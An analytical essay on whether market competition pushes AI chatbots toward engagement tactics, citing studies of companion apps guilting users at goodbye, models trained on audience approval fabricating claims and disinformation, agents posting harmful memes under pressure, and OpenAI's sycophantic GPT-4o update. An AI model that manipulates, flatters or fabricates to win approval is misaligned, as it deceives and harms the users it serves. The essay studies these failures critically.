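De Freitas and colleagues studied a more direct way of keeping users in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They had GPT-4o play the user in chats with six companion apps. After four exchanges, GPT-4o sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now", and two coders classified the app's reply. The study collected 200 replies from each app.

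| App | Replies that used emotional manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon or suggested that the companion would suffer without her. Others hinted at something she would miss, and a few described physically holding her back. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies, so companion apps evidently don't have to pressure users to stay. The audit can't show whether the other companies intended these replies, because a model may also learn clingy behavior from fiction in its training data, and on some of the apps users create the characters.

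In an experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye, and the companion gave each a randomly assigned type of reply. After a polite farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other manipulative replies held them for between 42 and 63 seconds. The hint of a secret made people curious and the pushier replies made some angry enough to answer back, but enjoyment did not explain why they stayed.

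A minute and a half is short, and it is hard not to reply to a promise of one more thing. The experiment also covers only one conversation, so it doesn't show that these tactics keep customers for months. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app. A neutral goodbye scored 46, a plea not to be abandoned scored 70, and a reply in which the companion grabbed the user by the arm scored 74. But the hint of one more thing scored 43, no worse than the neutral goodbye.

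People therefore showed no sign of punishing the tactic that held them longest. They were only stating their intentions about an imaginary company, but their answers fit the behaviour of the naive users in Banchio and colleagues' model. A provider that tested how its tactics affected both engagement and cancellations might well drop the pleading and keep the hints.

De Freitas and colleagues also note that companion apps have long sessions but lose many of their users in the long run. Those users may still spend a lot of unwanted time on an app before they leave.

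### But switching is easy

The strongest evidence against the fourth premise comes from paying customers. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study by Egan, Russel, Shi and Yao of American card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. *Paying AI users switch readily with retention rates of less than 50%* (Kitson, 2026) reports that only 20 to 45 per cent of customers were still with their original provider after a year, and the rest had switched or cancelled. A provider that loses more than half of its customers in a year can't assume they will stay.

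According to data from the bank PNC, reported by CBS News, AI subscriptions are "getting stickier" and last seven months on average. This sounds more favourable to providers, but the two findings are compatible, since a customer who stays for seven months still leaves within the year.

But only 2.9 per cent of consumers in the card data paid for one of these services in April 2026. People who don't pay have no monthly bill to prompt them to reconsider, and their behaviour is harder to interpret. Most people in Zou's survey relied mainly on one assistant but had tried another. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82 per cent of 237 respondents had used at least two models in the past six months, though the sample is small and the figure includes occasional use. Most users therefore know of an alternative and have some idea how to use it, unlike many customers of banks or electricity companies.

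Using several chatbots can also be a sign of dissatisfaction. Among the 45 Claude users who rated Claude in *Beyond Benchmarks*, those who used more models were less satisfied with it (a correlation of −0.39). They may have been looking for something better, and a provider that disappoints such people is likely to lose them.

ChatGPT's share of global chatbot users fell below half in March 2026 and to 46.4 per cent by the end of May, according to Sensor Tower figures in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*. ChatGPT still had 1.1 billion monthly users, so much of the decline reflects rivals' growth rather than departures. The evidence of people leaving is clearer after OpenAI announced a deal with the US Department of Defense. ChatGPT's daily rate of uninstalls rose by 200 per cent in a month, and Claude reached the top of Apple's download charts in the United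 States and Canada, as EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share* reported.

Users can leave a chatbot when they object to something its maker has done. But the defence deal was public news, so users only had to read about it to decide. Before leaving over flattery, they have to notice that the chatbot agrees with them too much and be bothered by it. The card data also suggest that paying customers often move when a rival releases a new model. This gives every provider a strong reason to build better models, but little reason to make them less flattering if customers aren't comparing them on flattery.

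## Creators, sellers and campaigns competing for the same audience

Providers compete for users' attention, and so do the video makers, shops and political campaigns that reach people through providers' products. Each wants people to choose its message over the others. A provider ranks these messages but doesn't write them, so it can end up with content that nobody at the company asked for. In economic models, ranking by engagement can fill a platform with clickbait, and sometimes it even lowers engagement. Experiments with AI-written messages show that training a model to win an audience's approval can make it less truthful, though the evidence that rivalry causes this is much weaker.

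### Quality and tricks

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who each make one item and want a platform to recommend it. A creator chooses the item's quality, q, and the amount of gaming tricks in it, g. Tricks are anything that raises engagement but makes the item worse for the user, such as a sensational headline or an insult that provokes people into replying. In the paper's main example:

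User's utility = q − g/t + α

Engagement = q + g

Creator's cost = q + γg

Here t is the user's tolerance for tricks, and α is the value of an item that took no effort to make. The cost of tricks, γ, is below 1, so tricks raise engagement with less effort than quality does. The platform recommends the item with the most engagement among those that give the user a utility of at least zero, since she would leave if offered anything worse. A creator gains 1 if the platform recommends its item, and bears its costs either way. With slightly different formulas, the model also covers the feeds that Kleinberg and colleagues studied, where q makes a feed interesting for longer and g makes it more tempting.

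Creators may combine good content with clickbait instead of specialising in one, because higher quality lets them add more tricks before the user would rather leave. A well-researched documentary, for example, can have a more misleading title than a poorly researched one without driving viewers away. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when all users are alike and tricks take money or effort, an item with more tricks never has lower quality than one with fewer.

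They checked this prediction against a survey in which 1,730 people rated tweets from their own Twitter feeds. They measured tricks by the tweet author's anger and quality by the number of likes. Angrier tweets did get more likes, with a rank correlation of 0.13 in feeds ranked by engagement and 0.09 in chronological ones, though there was essentially no correlation for non-political tweets in chronological feeds. But likes are a form of engagement, so the data may show only that anger attracts likes, which could be true even if angry tweets were worse in every other way.

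### An example with two creators

Suppose there are two creators, tricks are free, t is 1 and α is 0.5. A creator that makes an item of quality q can add tricks up to q + 0.5 before the user leaves. Because tricks raise engagement, the creator adds as many as that limit allows. The higher-quality item then wins because it can include more tricks.

Neither creator can settle on a fixed quality, because the other could go slightly higher and win every time. In equilibrium, each picks its quality at random between 0 and 1. A creator that picks 0.6 wins with probability 0.6 and spends 0.6, so it breaks even on average, as it would with any other choice in that range. The better of the two items has an average quality of two thirds.

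The table compares this with other ways of recommending, using averages for the item that the user sees.

| How the platform recommends | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement, with free tricks | 0.67 | 1.17 | 1.83 | 0 |
| By engagement, with γ = 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 1.44 | 0.002 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| At random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

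When creators can use tricks to raise engagement without effort, ranking by engagement produces as much quality as ranking by quality, but the tricks cancel out everything the user would have gained. She would do better with random recommendations, even though neither creator would then make any effort. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this holds whenever users are alike and get some value from items made without effort. If such items are worth nothing to them, engagement ranking and random recommendation both leave users with no benefit. If users differ, engagement ranking can serve them better than random recommendation.

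The creators are also worse off. Each earns 0.5 on average under random recommendation but nothing in the other three rows, because they spend all their potential gains trying to beat each other. That spending helps the user only if the platform ranks by quality.

In this model, quality falls when tricks take more effort, because creators have to put some of their effort into tricks. Immorlica and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms publish their ranking formulas, so that creators waste less effort working out how to game them. In the example, though, reducing the effort tricks take from γ = 0.2 to zero raises quality by about 0.2 but leaves the user no better off, so this is a good argument for transparency only if we care about quality for its own sake.

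### How ranking by engagement can lose engagement

In the table, ranking by engagement at least gives the platform what it wants, but this can fail when users differ in their tolerance for tricks. Suppose tricks are free, α is 1, half of users refuse any item with tricks, and the other half accept tricks up to (1 + q)/2.

Each creator must choose which half of the audience to pursue, because pleasing both would cost too much. In equilibrium, each creator makes a clean item half the time, with quality between 0 and 0.5, and an item full of tricks the other half, with quality between 0 and 0.25. Average engagement is about 0.41. If the platform ranked by quality instead, creators would compete for the whole audience, quality would range from 0 to 1, and engagement would average 0.67 without any tricks.

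Engagement ranking does worse here for two reasons. First, a creator who can win only half of the users has less incentive to invest in quality. Second, a quarter of the time both creators make items full of tricks, so the users who refuse tricks leave. Immorlica and colleagues prove the result for a large number of user types, and their numerical estimates suggest it also holds for as few as two.

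So a provider whose investors and advertisers reward engagement may still have a selfish reason not to rank by it. But quality, like user welfare, would be harder to measure than engagement. And if the provider's users are all alike, ranking by engagement produces at least as much engagement as ranking by quality. A provider that tests a new ranking formula for a week would also miss the problem, because creators need time to respond.

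### Creators who compete by serving people better

As with providers, competition between creators can help users if engagement and welfare rise together. *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (Acharya, Vangala and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a user engages with an item exactly as much as she benefits from it. In its model, creators decide how to divide their content among the features that a recommender system uses to describe people's tastes.

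For example, suppose 60 viewers want cooking videos, 40 want chess videos, and there are two creators. If both make cooking videos, they get 30 viewers each. Either one could get 40 by switching to chess, and then every viewer would have something to watch. If 80 viewers wanted cooking and only 20 wanted chess, both creators would stay with cooking, since 40 viewers each is better than 20, and the chess fans would get nothing.

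Acharya and colleagues prove that, in equilibrium, each creator concentrates on a single feature. In simulations with synthetic data and with real data on films, music and clothing rental, different creators chose different features. Users did best when the platform nearly always showed them the closest match, and showing them more items at random made them worse off. With the two clickbait creators, by contrast, random recommendation beat engagement ranking.

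The good result follows from assuming that engagement equals benefit, so it is not evidence that real platforms work this way. But it shows that the tricks, rather than competition itself, cause the damage in the clickbait model.

### Training AI to win an audience

Creators, sellers and campaigns can now have AI write their messages, and can train it on how audiences respond. *Moloch's Bargain*, by El and Zou, tested the effects of such training on two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in three settings. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics based on Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements based on candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles. Each setting had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

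For each item, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played each person, following a short character description. El and Zou then trained the model in one of two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, it learned to imitate the message the majority preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. In text feedback, it also learned to predict what each simulated person thought of the two messages.

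Finally, each trained model competed against its untrained version, and GPT-4o checked the messages for misconduct. El and Zou summarise the results in pairs:

- In sales, a 6.3 per cent gain came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing.
- In elections, a 4.9 per cent gain in votes came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric.
- On social media, a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation and 16.3 per cent more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

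These headline figures have not changed between October 2025 and the listing for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

### What the percentages mean

The sales gain and the rise in misconduct are measured on different scales. The 6.3 per cent sales gain means that simulated shoppers chose the trained model's pitch 56.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent in an even contest. The 14.0 per cent rise in misconduct is relative to a low starting rate, an increase from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of pitches.

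Some of the pairs also combine results from different models or training methods. The 6.3 per cent gain came from rejection fine-tuning of Llama, while the 14.0 per cent rise in misrepresentation came from training Llama with text feedback. In elections, the gain in votes came from Llama and the misconduct figures from Qwen. The social media figures all come from one model, Qwen trained with text feedback. The table matches each success rate with misconduct by the same model.

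| Setting and misconduct | Model and training | Contests won | Misconduct before | Misconduct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
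| Social media, disinformation | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The sales result is very unreliable because the whole 14 per cent rise comes from one of three runs of the misconduct check. El and Zou found that the check flagged 18, 26 and 26 of the untrained Llama's 1,024 pitches, and 28, 26 and 26 after training with text feedback. By contrast, the rise in Qwen's social media disinformation was large and consistent, from about 17 posts to about 49 in every run. But the same training made Llama's posts more accurate and more popular.

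When the paper first appeared, a reader of the blog Language Log mocked the "spurious precision" of figures such as 188.6 per cent. The complaint is fair, since "from 17 posts in a thousand to 49" would have been more informative. The paper also gives two different averages for the rise in misrepresentation, 19.4 per cent and 29.1 per cent, because the lower figure counts the two untrained models as zeros.

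### Could the detectors tell?

GPT-4o flagged a message as disinformation if it contained numbers that were not in the source. One flagged post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the figure in the article was at least 78. This test would miss a false claim that contained no number. A pitch counted as misrepresentation if it recommended, justified or played down unfair or deceptive business conduct. That differs slightly from misdescribing the product, as one pitch did when it called a watch case silicone although the product description never mentioned the material.

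The populism check flagged charged phrases such as "take back", which appeared in about a quarter of statements even before training. El and Zou count populism as misconduct because it oversimplifies issues and sets groups against each other. But a candidate can use such phrases honestly, so this result is weaker evidence of harm than an invented statistic.

El and Zou compared the checks with human judgement on 20 messages for each type of misconduct. The misrepresentation check caught 8 of 10 bad pitches and cleared all 10 good ones. The check for encouraging harmful behaviour caught only 6 of 10 bad messages. Ten good pitches are too few to validate a detector of misconduct this rare. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of good pitches would usually clear all 10, but in the sales setting nearly half the pitches it flagged would be good.

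### Do simulated audiences behave like people?

El and Zou took their simulated people from an existing set of fictional profiles, so the audience included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. They repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Training still made the models more appealing to the audience, and misrepresentation and populism still rose, by 18 and 19 per cent on average. But election disinformation did not rise on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by about 6 per cent, so whether training leads to misbehaviour depends partly on the audience.

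The latest version of the paper adds a test with real people. El and Zou showed them pairs of pitches for 49 products, one from Llama before training and one from after. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 per cent, almost the same as the 55.9 per cent in the simulation. This is good evidence that what the model learned from simulated shoppers also works on people. (El and Zou treated all 925 choices as independent, though they came from only 38 participants, so the result is less certain than their calculation implies.)

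The test doesn't show that people reward deception. Participants chose between two descriptions of a product they would never receive, so a false claim couldn't disappoint them. Real customers can read reviews, return the product or complain, and El and Zou accept that this might discourage fabrication. They also point out that simulated customers will be fairly realistic if people let AI assistants shop for them. In that case, sellers may train their models to appeal to other models. Those shopping models might be better than people at checking claims, or easier to fool.

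### Is rivalry the cause?

El and Zou's experiment is about competition in its title and setting, but the models had no rival during training. Each model learned from an audience's choice between two of its own drafts. A company with no competitors could train its model the same way to learn which pitch its customers preferred. The simulated shoppers also had to buy one of the two products, so every sale the trained model gained was one the other lost, and the experiment couldn't have found that better pitches raised total sales.

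A later experiment found a similar effect with no rival, since the prosecutor in it faced no defence lawyer. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used 1,221 historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. An AI prosecutor tried to convince an AI juror of the defendant's guilt over three exchanges, using only a fixed list of evidence. The researchers trained the prosecutor by rewarding it for how far the juror's belief moved.

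When the juror started out thinking guilt unlikely, training increased the prosecutor's fabricated claims from about one per trial to more than six. It also made the prosecutor more persuasive. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smaller of the two main models moved the juror's belief by 0.49 before training and 0.86 afterwards. The exact numbers are uncertain because the juror was also an AI, and the same model identified the fabrications. But optimising for approval was evidently enough to produce misconduct here.

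Rivalry could still make fabrication worse. The prosecutor made false claims in 73 per cent of trials with a neutral juror and in nearly all trials with a sceptical one. If competition between sellers makes customers harder to win over, as a sceptical juror is, each seller might learn to fabricate more, though the experiment didn't test this.

Competition also discourages sellers from training their models to be honest. When Wei and colleagues penalised the prosecutor for manipulative or dishonest tactics, it used fewer than half as many, but its persuasiveness rose by only about a quarter, compared with three quarters or more without the penalty. A seller without rivals could accept the less persuasive model and keep most of its customers, but one whose rivals trained without a penalty might lose them. Teaching the model to recognise its own fabrications made it almost perfect at recognising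 them, but it still used about as many forbidden tactics as before.

### Does misconduct win?

The argument from competition also requires that misconduct helps competitors succeed. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI agents that chose which memes to post in a simulated online community. Some of the memes were harmful, such as those with slurs or fabricated claims. When the researchers told the agents that they would be eliminated if they didn't earn enough approval, all ten models chose harmful memes more often, by 15 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's rate of choosing them rose from 39 to 61 per cent.

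The pressure changed the agents' choices even without a rival, but six of the ten models earned a lower return under it. In tournaments between agents, those that posted fewer harmful memes finished higher overall. Sakib and colleagues had given harmful memes the highest basic reward in about 70 per cent of cases where they suited the community, along with a 30 per cent chance of removal. The agents did not have these numbers. They seem to have acted on the assumption that shocking content earns high rewards, and to have done so more under pressure.

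The researchers set these rewards, so the tournament can't show whether harmful content wins on real platforms. It does show that agents under pressure can behave badly even when doing so hurts them in the market. A provider that wanted less harmful content could not rely on removals alone, because agents kept choosing harmful memes at high rates after having one removed.

The closest test of actual rivals is *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), which examined 2,583 emails between AI agents running competing businesses. Nobody designed the setting to provoke dishonesty, but 12.6 per cent of the emails were misaligned, mostly because they made false claims the sender could have checked. More capable models were no more likely than weaker ones to send misaligned emails.

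All of these businesses had competitors, so there is no business without competitors to compare them with. Agents were more likely to mislead others when their stock was low, which resembles the effect of pressure in the meme experiment, and after they had received a misleading email themselves. If receiving misleading emails causes agents to mislead others, a dishonest seller harms more than its own customers, because it also makes the sellers it deals with less honest. But misleading emails became less common as the businesses went on operating, which would be unexpected if competition kept lowering standards.

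## Whether chatbot makers compete by flattering users

Sycophancy is a good test of the argument because providers can change how much their chatbots flatter users, and researchers can measure the result. The argument predicts that users reward flattery, that providers respond by supplying it, and that competition keeps it above the level that serves users best. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o closely fits the first two predictions. But a large 2026 experiment found that people slightly disliked extra sycophancy and that chatbots have not become more sycophantic since 2024. The two pieces of evidence are compatible if providers have already settled near the amount of flattery users like best, which may still be more than is good for them.

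### How a flattering update passed its tests

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in early 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that the company finished releasing on 25 April.

OpenAI trains such an update in two stages. The model first learns to imitate examples of good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and the training process scores them and makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

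The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the chatbot's memory and newer training data. Each change had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it alone. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

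Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together, as an invented example shows. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If all the weight is on the main signal, training favours the candid answer. Moving a fifth of the weight to approval leaves the candid answer ahead, by 0.74 to 0.66. A second change of the same size puts the flattering answer ahead, by 0.72 to 0.68. An engineer who tested either change alone would have seen the candid answer still ahead.

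Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests. The results looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' reactions over the testers' impressions, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

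By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. Its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

Companies rarely document this kind of mistake so fully. OpenAI had a measure of user approval and a warning about quality, and it went with the approval measure. But neither statement mentions rivals, and a monopolist that trained its chatbot on thumbs-up ratings could have made the same mistake. The statements therefore support the first two premises, that engagement and welfare diverge and that providers have reason to pursue engagement, but they don't show that competition was responsible.

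### What employees told the New York Times

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes the same events from inside the company. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for The New York Times, some with OpenAI's approval and some anonymously, so readers can't identify the sources for parts of the account.

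Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said that in early 2023 OpenAI began tracking how often people used the chatbot, and that some colleagues objected. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success. OpenAI's later promise about time spent would not rule out trying to raise that rate.

Engineers had produced many candidate versions of the April update. Four employees said one version, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user, and three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss it. If these accounts are accurate, the testers' objection was more specific than "slightly off", the description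 in the company's official account, and the company knew that HH raised return visits as well as ratings.

The rollback also fixed less than it seemed to. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March that it described as more balanced. But Sam Altman had written publicly that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. Users who wanted those improvements therefore got the flattery too. Public ridicule had led OpenAI to withdraw the most blatantly sycophantic version, but the milder one stayed in use through the spring and summer.

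People in the A/B test liked HH, but many others complained about it within days. One possible reason is that a tester sees only the praise for her own ideas, while people on social media could see the chatbot praising everyone's, which made the praise less meaningful. HH told one user, who had asked mockingly, that a café for soggy cereal "has potential". If that is the explanation, users punish flattery mainly when it is obvious enough to share as a joke, and a provider that flatters more subtly is less likely to face a backlash.

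### Users who missed the old model

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October Altman said the company had dealt with the serious mental health problems, and ChatGPT began offering a choice of personalities, including "candid", "quirky" and "friendly".

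Turley declared a "Code Orange" that month, according to four employees with access to OpenAI's internal messages. He wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year.

This is the most direct evidence that competition pushes a provider back toward flattery, but it is not proof. Nobody has reported that the memo called for a more flattering chatbot, and OpenAI could also have reached the target by making ChatGPT faster or more accurate. A company spokesperson said OpenAI tracks whether users return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. That is often true, though HH seems to have raised return visits too. At the least, a manager who reads that a safer model is losing users to competitors will find it harder to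 argue for making the next one less flattering.

GPT-4o remained popular with some users. In November 2025, when OpenAI told outside developers that they would lose access to a version of it on 16 February 2026, a report collected by Ground News' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* still called it a "fan-favorite". The loudest complaints about GPT-4o that April were that it flattered too much, while the loudest complaints about its successor were that it wasn't warm enough. These complaints may have come from different people, and neither group necessarily resembles the hundreds of millions of users who didn't complain, so complaints are a poor guide to how much flattery most users want.

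Doubts about evidence also delayed a safeguard at OpenAI. Its safety researchers had studied heavy users with a team at MIT, and the work led to the idea of suggesting a break during very long sessions. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some colleagues thought the study was too small and badly designed, and that the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team. OpenAI added the reminders only months later, after reports of severe harm. A provider will drift toward engagement, even if nobody intends it, when it demands strong evidence before discouraging use but needs only a favourable A/B test to encourage it.

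### Flattery across 104 models

The GPT-4o episode concerns one company. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for the same pressure across the market as part of an experiment on how sycophantic advice affects people's choices (*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 2026).

About 1,500 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger or how to estimate a tax bill. They first said which way they were leaning. Before making the final choice, they either got no help, talked for up to four minutes to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one with an added instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2.

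The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. About 62 per cent of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77 per cent for the more sycophantic version. To compare both with commercial products, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages, two for each decision, to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the models behind the main consumer chatbots in September 2026.

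Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than its more flattering one. The first few models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but there was no significant trend from 2024 on, with an estimated change of −0.24 percentage points a year. Companies have therefore chosen not to make their chatbots much more flattering, although they could do so with a single instruction.

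The comparison has some weaknesses. In 27 per cent of cases, the model's reply contained no argument on either side, and Conlon and Schwardmann scored it as a neutral 50 per cent, which would hide some differences between models. They also had to use a newer AI judge for models added after April 2026 because the provider had withdrawn the old one. More importantly, they scored only the first reply to a question about an economic decision. Dana Calacci, a researcher at Pennsylvania State University, said in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people talk to a model. A company could leave first replies unchanged while its chatbot became more flattering over months of conversation with a user it remembers.

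A flat trend in flattery, even if measured perfectly, would count against a race in which each company keeps adding flattery to outdo its rivals. It would not refute the argument from competition, because a market that had already settled on too much flattery would also show no trend, since no company would have a reason to change. To tell whether competition led to such an equilibrium or never pushed companies toward flattery, we need to know how users would respond if a chatbot flattered them more or less.

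### What happened when people got more of it

After each conversation, Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants to rate the chatbot and say whether they wanted to use it again for a later decision. For 1 per cent of participants, one of these choices took effect.

People liked the more sycophantic version slightly less. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again, from an average of 65 per cent, although this last difference could easily be chance (p < 0.10). These effects are tiny, but if extra flattery reliably won customers, they should have been positive.

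In this experiment, a provider that wanted repeat customers would have done far better to improve its model than to make it more flattering. Participants were about 5.6 percentage points more likely to want to use GPT-5.2 again than GPT-4o, without knowing which one they had used. This result fits the evidence that paying customers tend to switch when a rival releases a new model.

Participants' preference for GPT-5.2 contrasts with the complaints of users who missed GPT-4o, but a participant who spent four minutes on a tax problem had not formed a friendship with the chatbot. A provider could improve its product for most people and still upset a devoted minority, who may be its heaviest users.

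Talking to the ordinary chatbot brought the decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, even though its advice favoured what each was already inclined to do. Of 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted the opposite. The gap between the two groups was 1.03 standard deviations without a chatbot and about 0.81 with the ordinary one. With the more sycophantic chatbot it was about 1.00, not significantly different from having no chatbot.

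Convergence isn't always an improvement. If a generous person and a mean one both move toward the middle, it is hard to say that either is better off. But on decisions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate, so a chatbot can be better than no advice even at its present level of sycophancy.

### The level users like best

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may be close to users' "bliss point", the amount of validation that people like best. Users enjoy added encouragement up to that point, after which the chatbot starts to seem fawning or stops being useful.

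That would explain why extra flattery doesn't sell, but it wouldn't mean the current amount is good for users. Each row in this invented example is a level of sycophancy a provider might choose.

| Sycophancy | Users' approval | User welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 8 | 9 | 1 |

Two providers that compete for approval both choose a sycophancy level of 6, although users' welfare is highest at 2. A researcher who then compares 6 with 8 would find that users dislike the more sycophantic version, as Conlon and Schwardmann did. She would be wrong to conclude that the market serves users well, because she would also need to test a chatbot at 4 or 2. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment didn't test any chatbot less sycophantic than the ordinary one.

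In the table, a provider that moves from 6 to 4 loses one point of approval, while its users gain three points of welfare. Any smooth curve is nearly flat around its peak, so a provider at the level users like best could flatter slightly less and lose very little approval. The small differences in the experiment are consistent with a curve this flat. But a company that competes for every percentage point of daily users might not accept even a small loss.

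Conlon and Schwardmann argue, more optimistically, that users may see through flattery. Someone who knows that chatbots tend to side with her can discount what they tell her. Consistent with this, the ordinary chatbot made choices converge more among people who use AI at least weekly, who may know better how it tends to respond.

Discounting a chatbot's praise only partly protects users. Suppose four of ten business plans are good, and a chatbot praises those four and three of the six bad ones. A naive user believes all seven are good. An experienced user knows that a praised plan has only a four-in-seven chance of being good, so flattery doesn't make her too optimistic on average. But she still can't tell the good plans from the bad ones, as she could with an honest chatbot's help. If she backs any plan that is more likely good than bad, she backs all seven, as the naive user does.

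If users discount praise from chatbots, that could also discourage a provider from making its chatbot honest while its rivals keep flattering. Until users learned that the chatbot's praise had become more reliable, they would discount it too, and the chatbot would seem colder than its rivals without seeming more reliable.

### Studies in which people preferred the flatterer

Several other experiments found that people prefer sycophantic chatbots. The best known is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In its most realistic part, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. Those who got a sycophantic version rated its answers about 9 per cent higher in quality and their likelihood of returning 13 per cent higher. They also trusted it more, though it made them less willing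 to repair the relationship with the other person.

In the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, however, one version of the chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the reverse, whatever the user had done. People may well prefer automatic approval to automatic condemnation and still like an honest answer better than either. The researchers had no neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval.

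*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found the same preference in politics. In three experiments with 3,285 people, participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them to ones that challenged them, and they regarded the agreeable ones as unbiased. The topics were gun control, abortion, immigration and healthcare (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). This matters for the fourth premise because a user who thinks her chatbot is impartial has no reason to leave it for a more balanced one.

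The study by Ibrahim and colleagues included a neutral chatbot, which they made by having a second model remove any validating language. They had 500 people try sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, without labels, and choose one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic version. They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

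| Study | Subject of the conversation | Versions compared | Preferred version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | A conflict in the user's own life | Approving, disapproving | Approving |
| Rathje and colleagues | Divisive political issues | Agreeing, disagreeing | Agreeing |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A personal problem | Sycophantic, neutral, challenging | Sycophantic |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | 30 economic decisions | Ordinary, more sycophantic | Ordinary, slightly |

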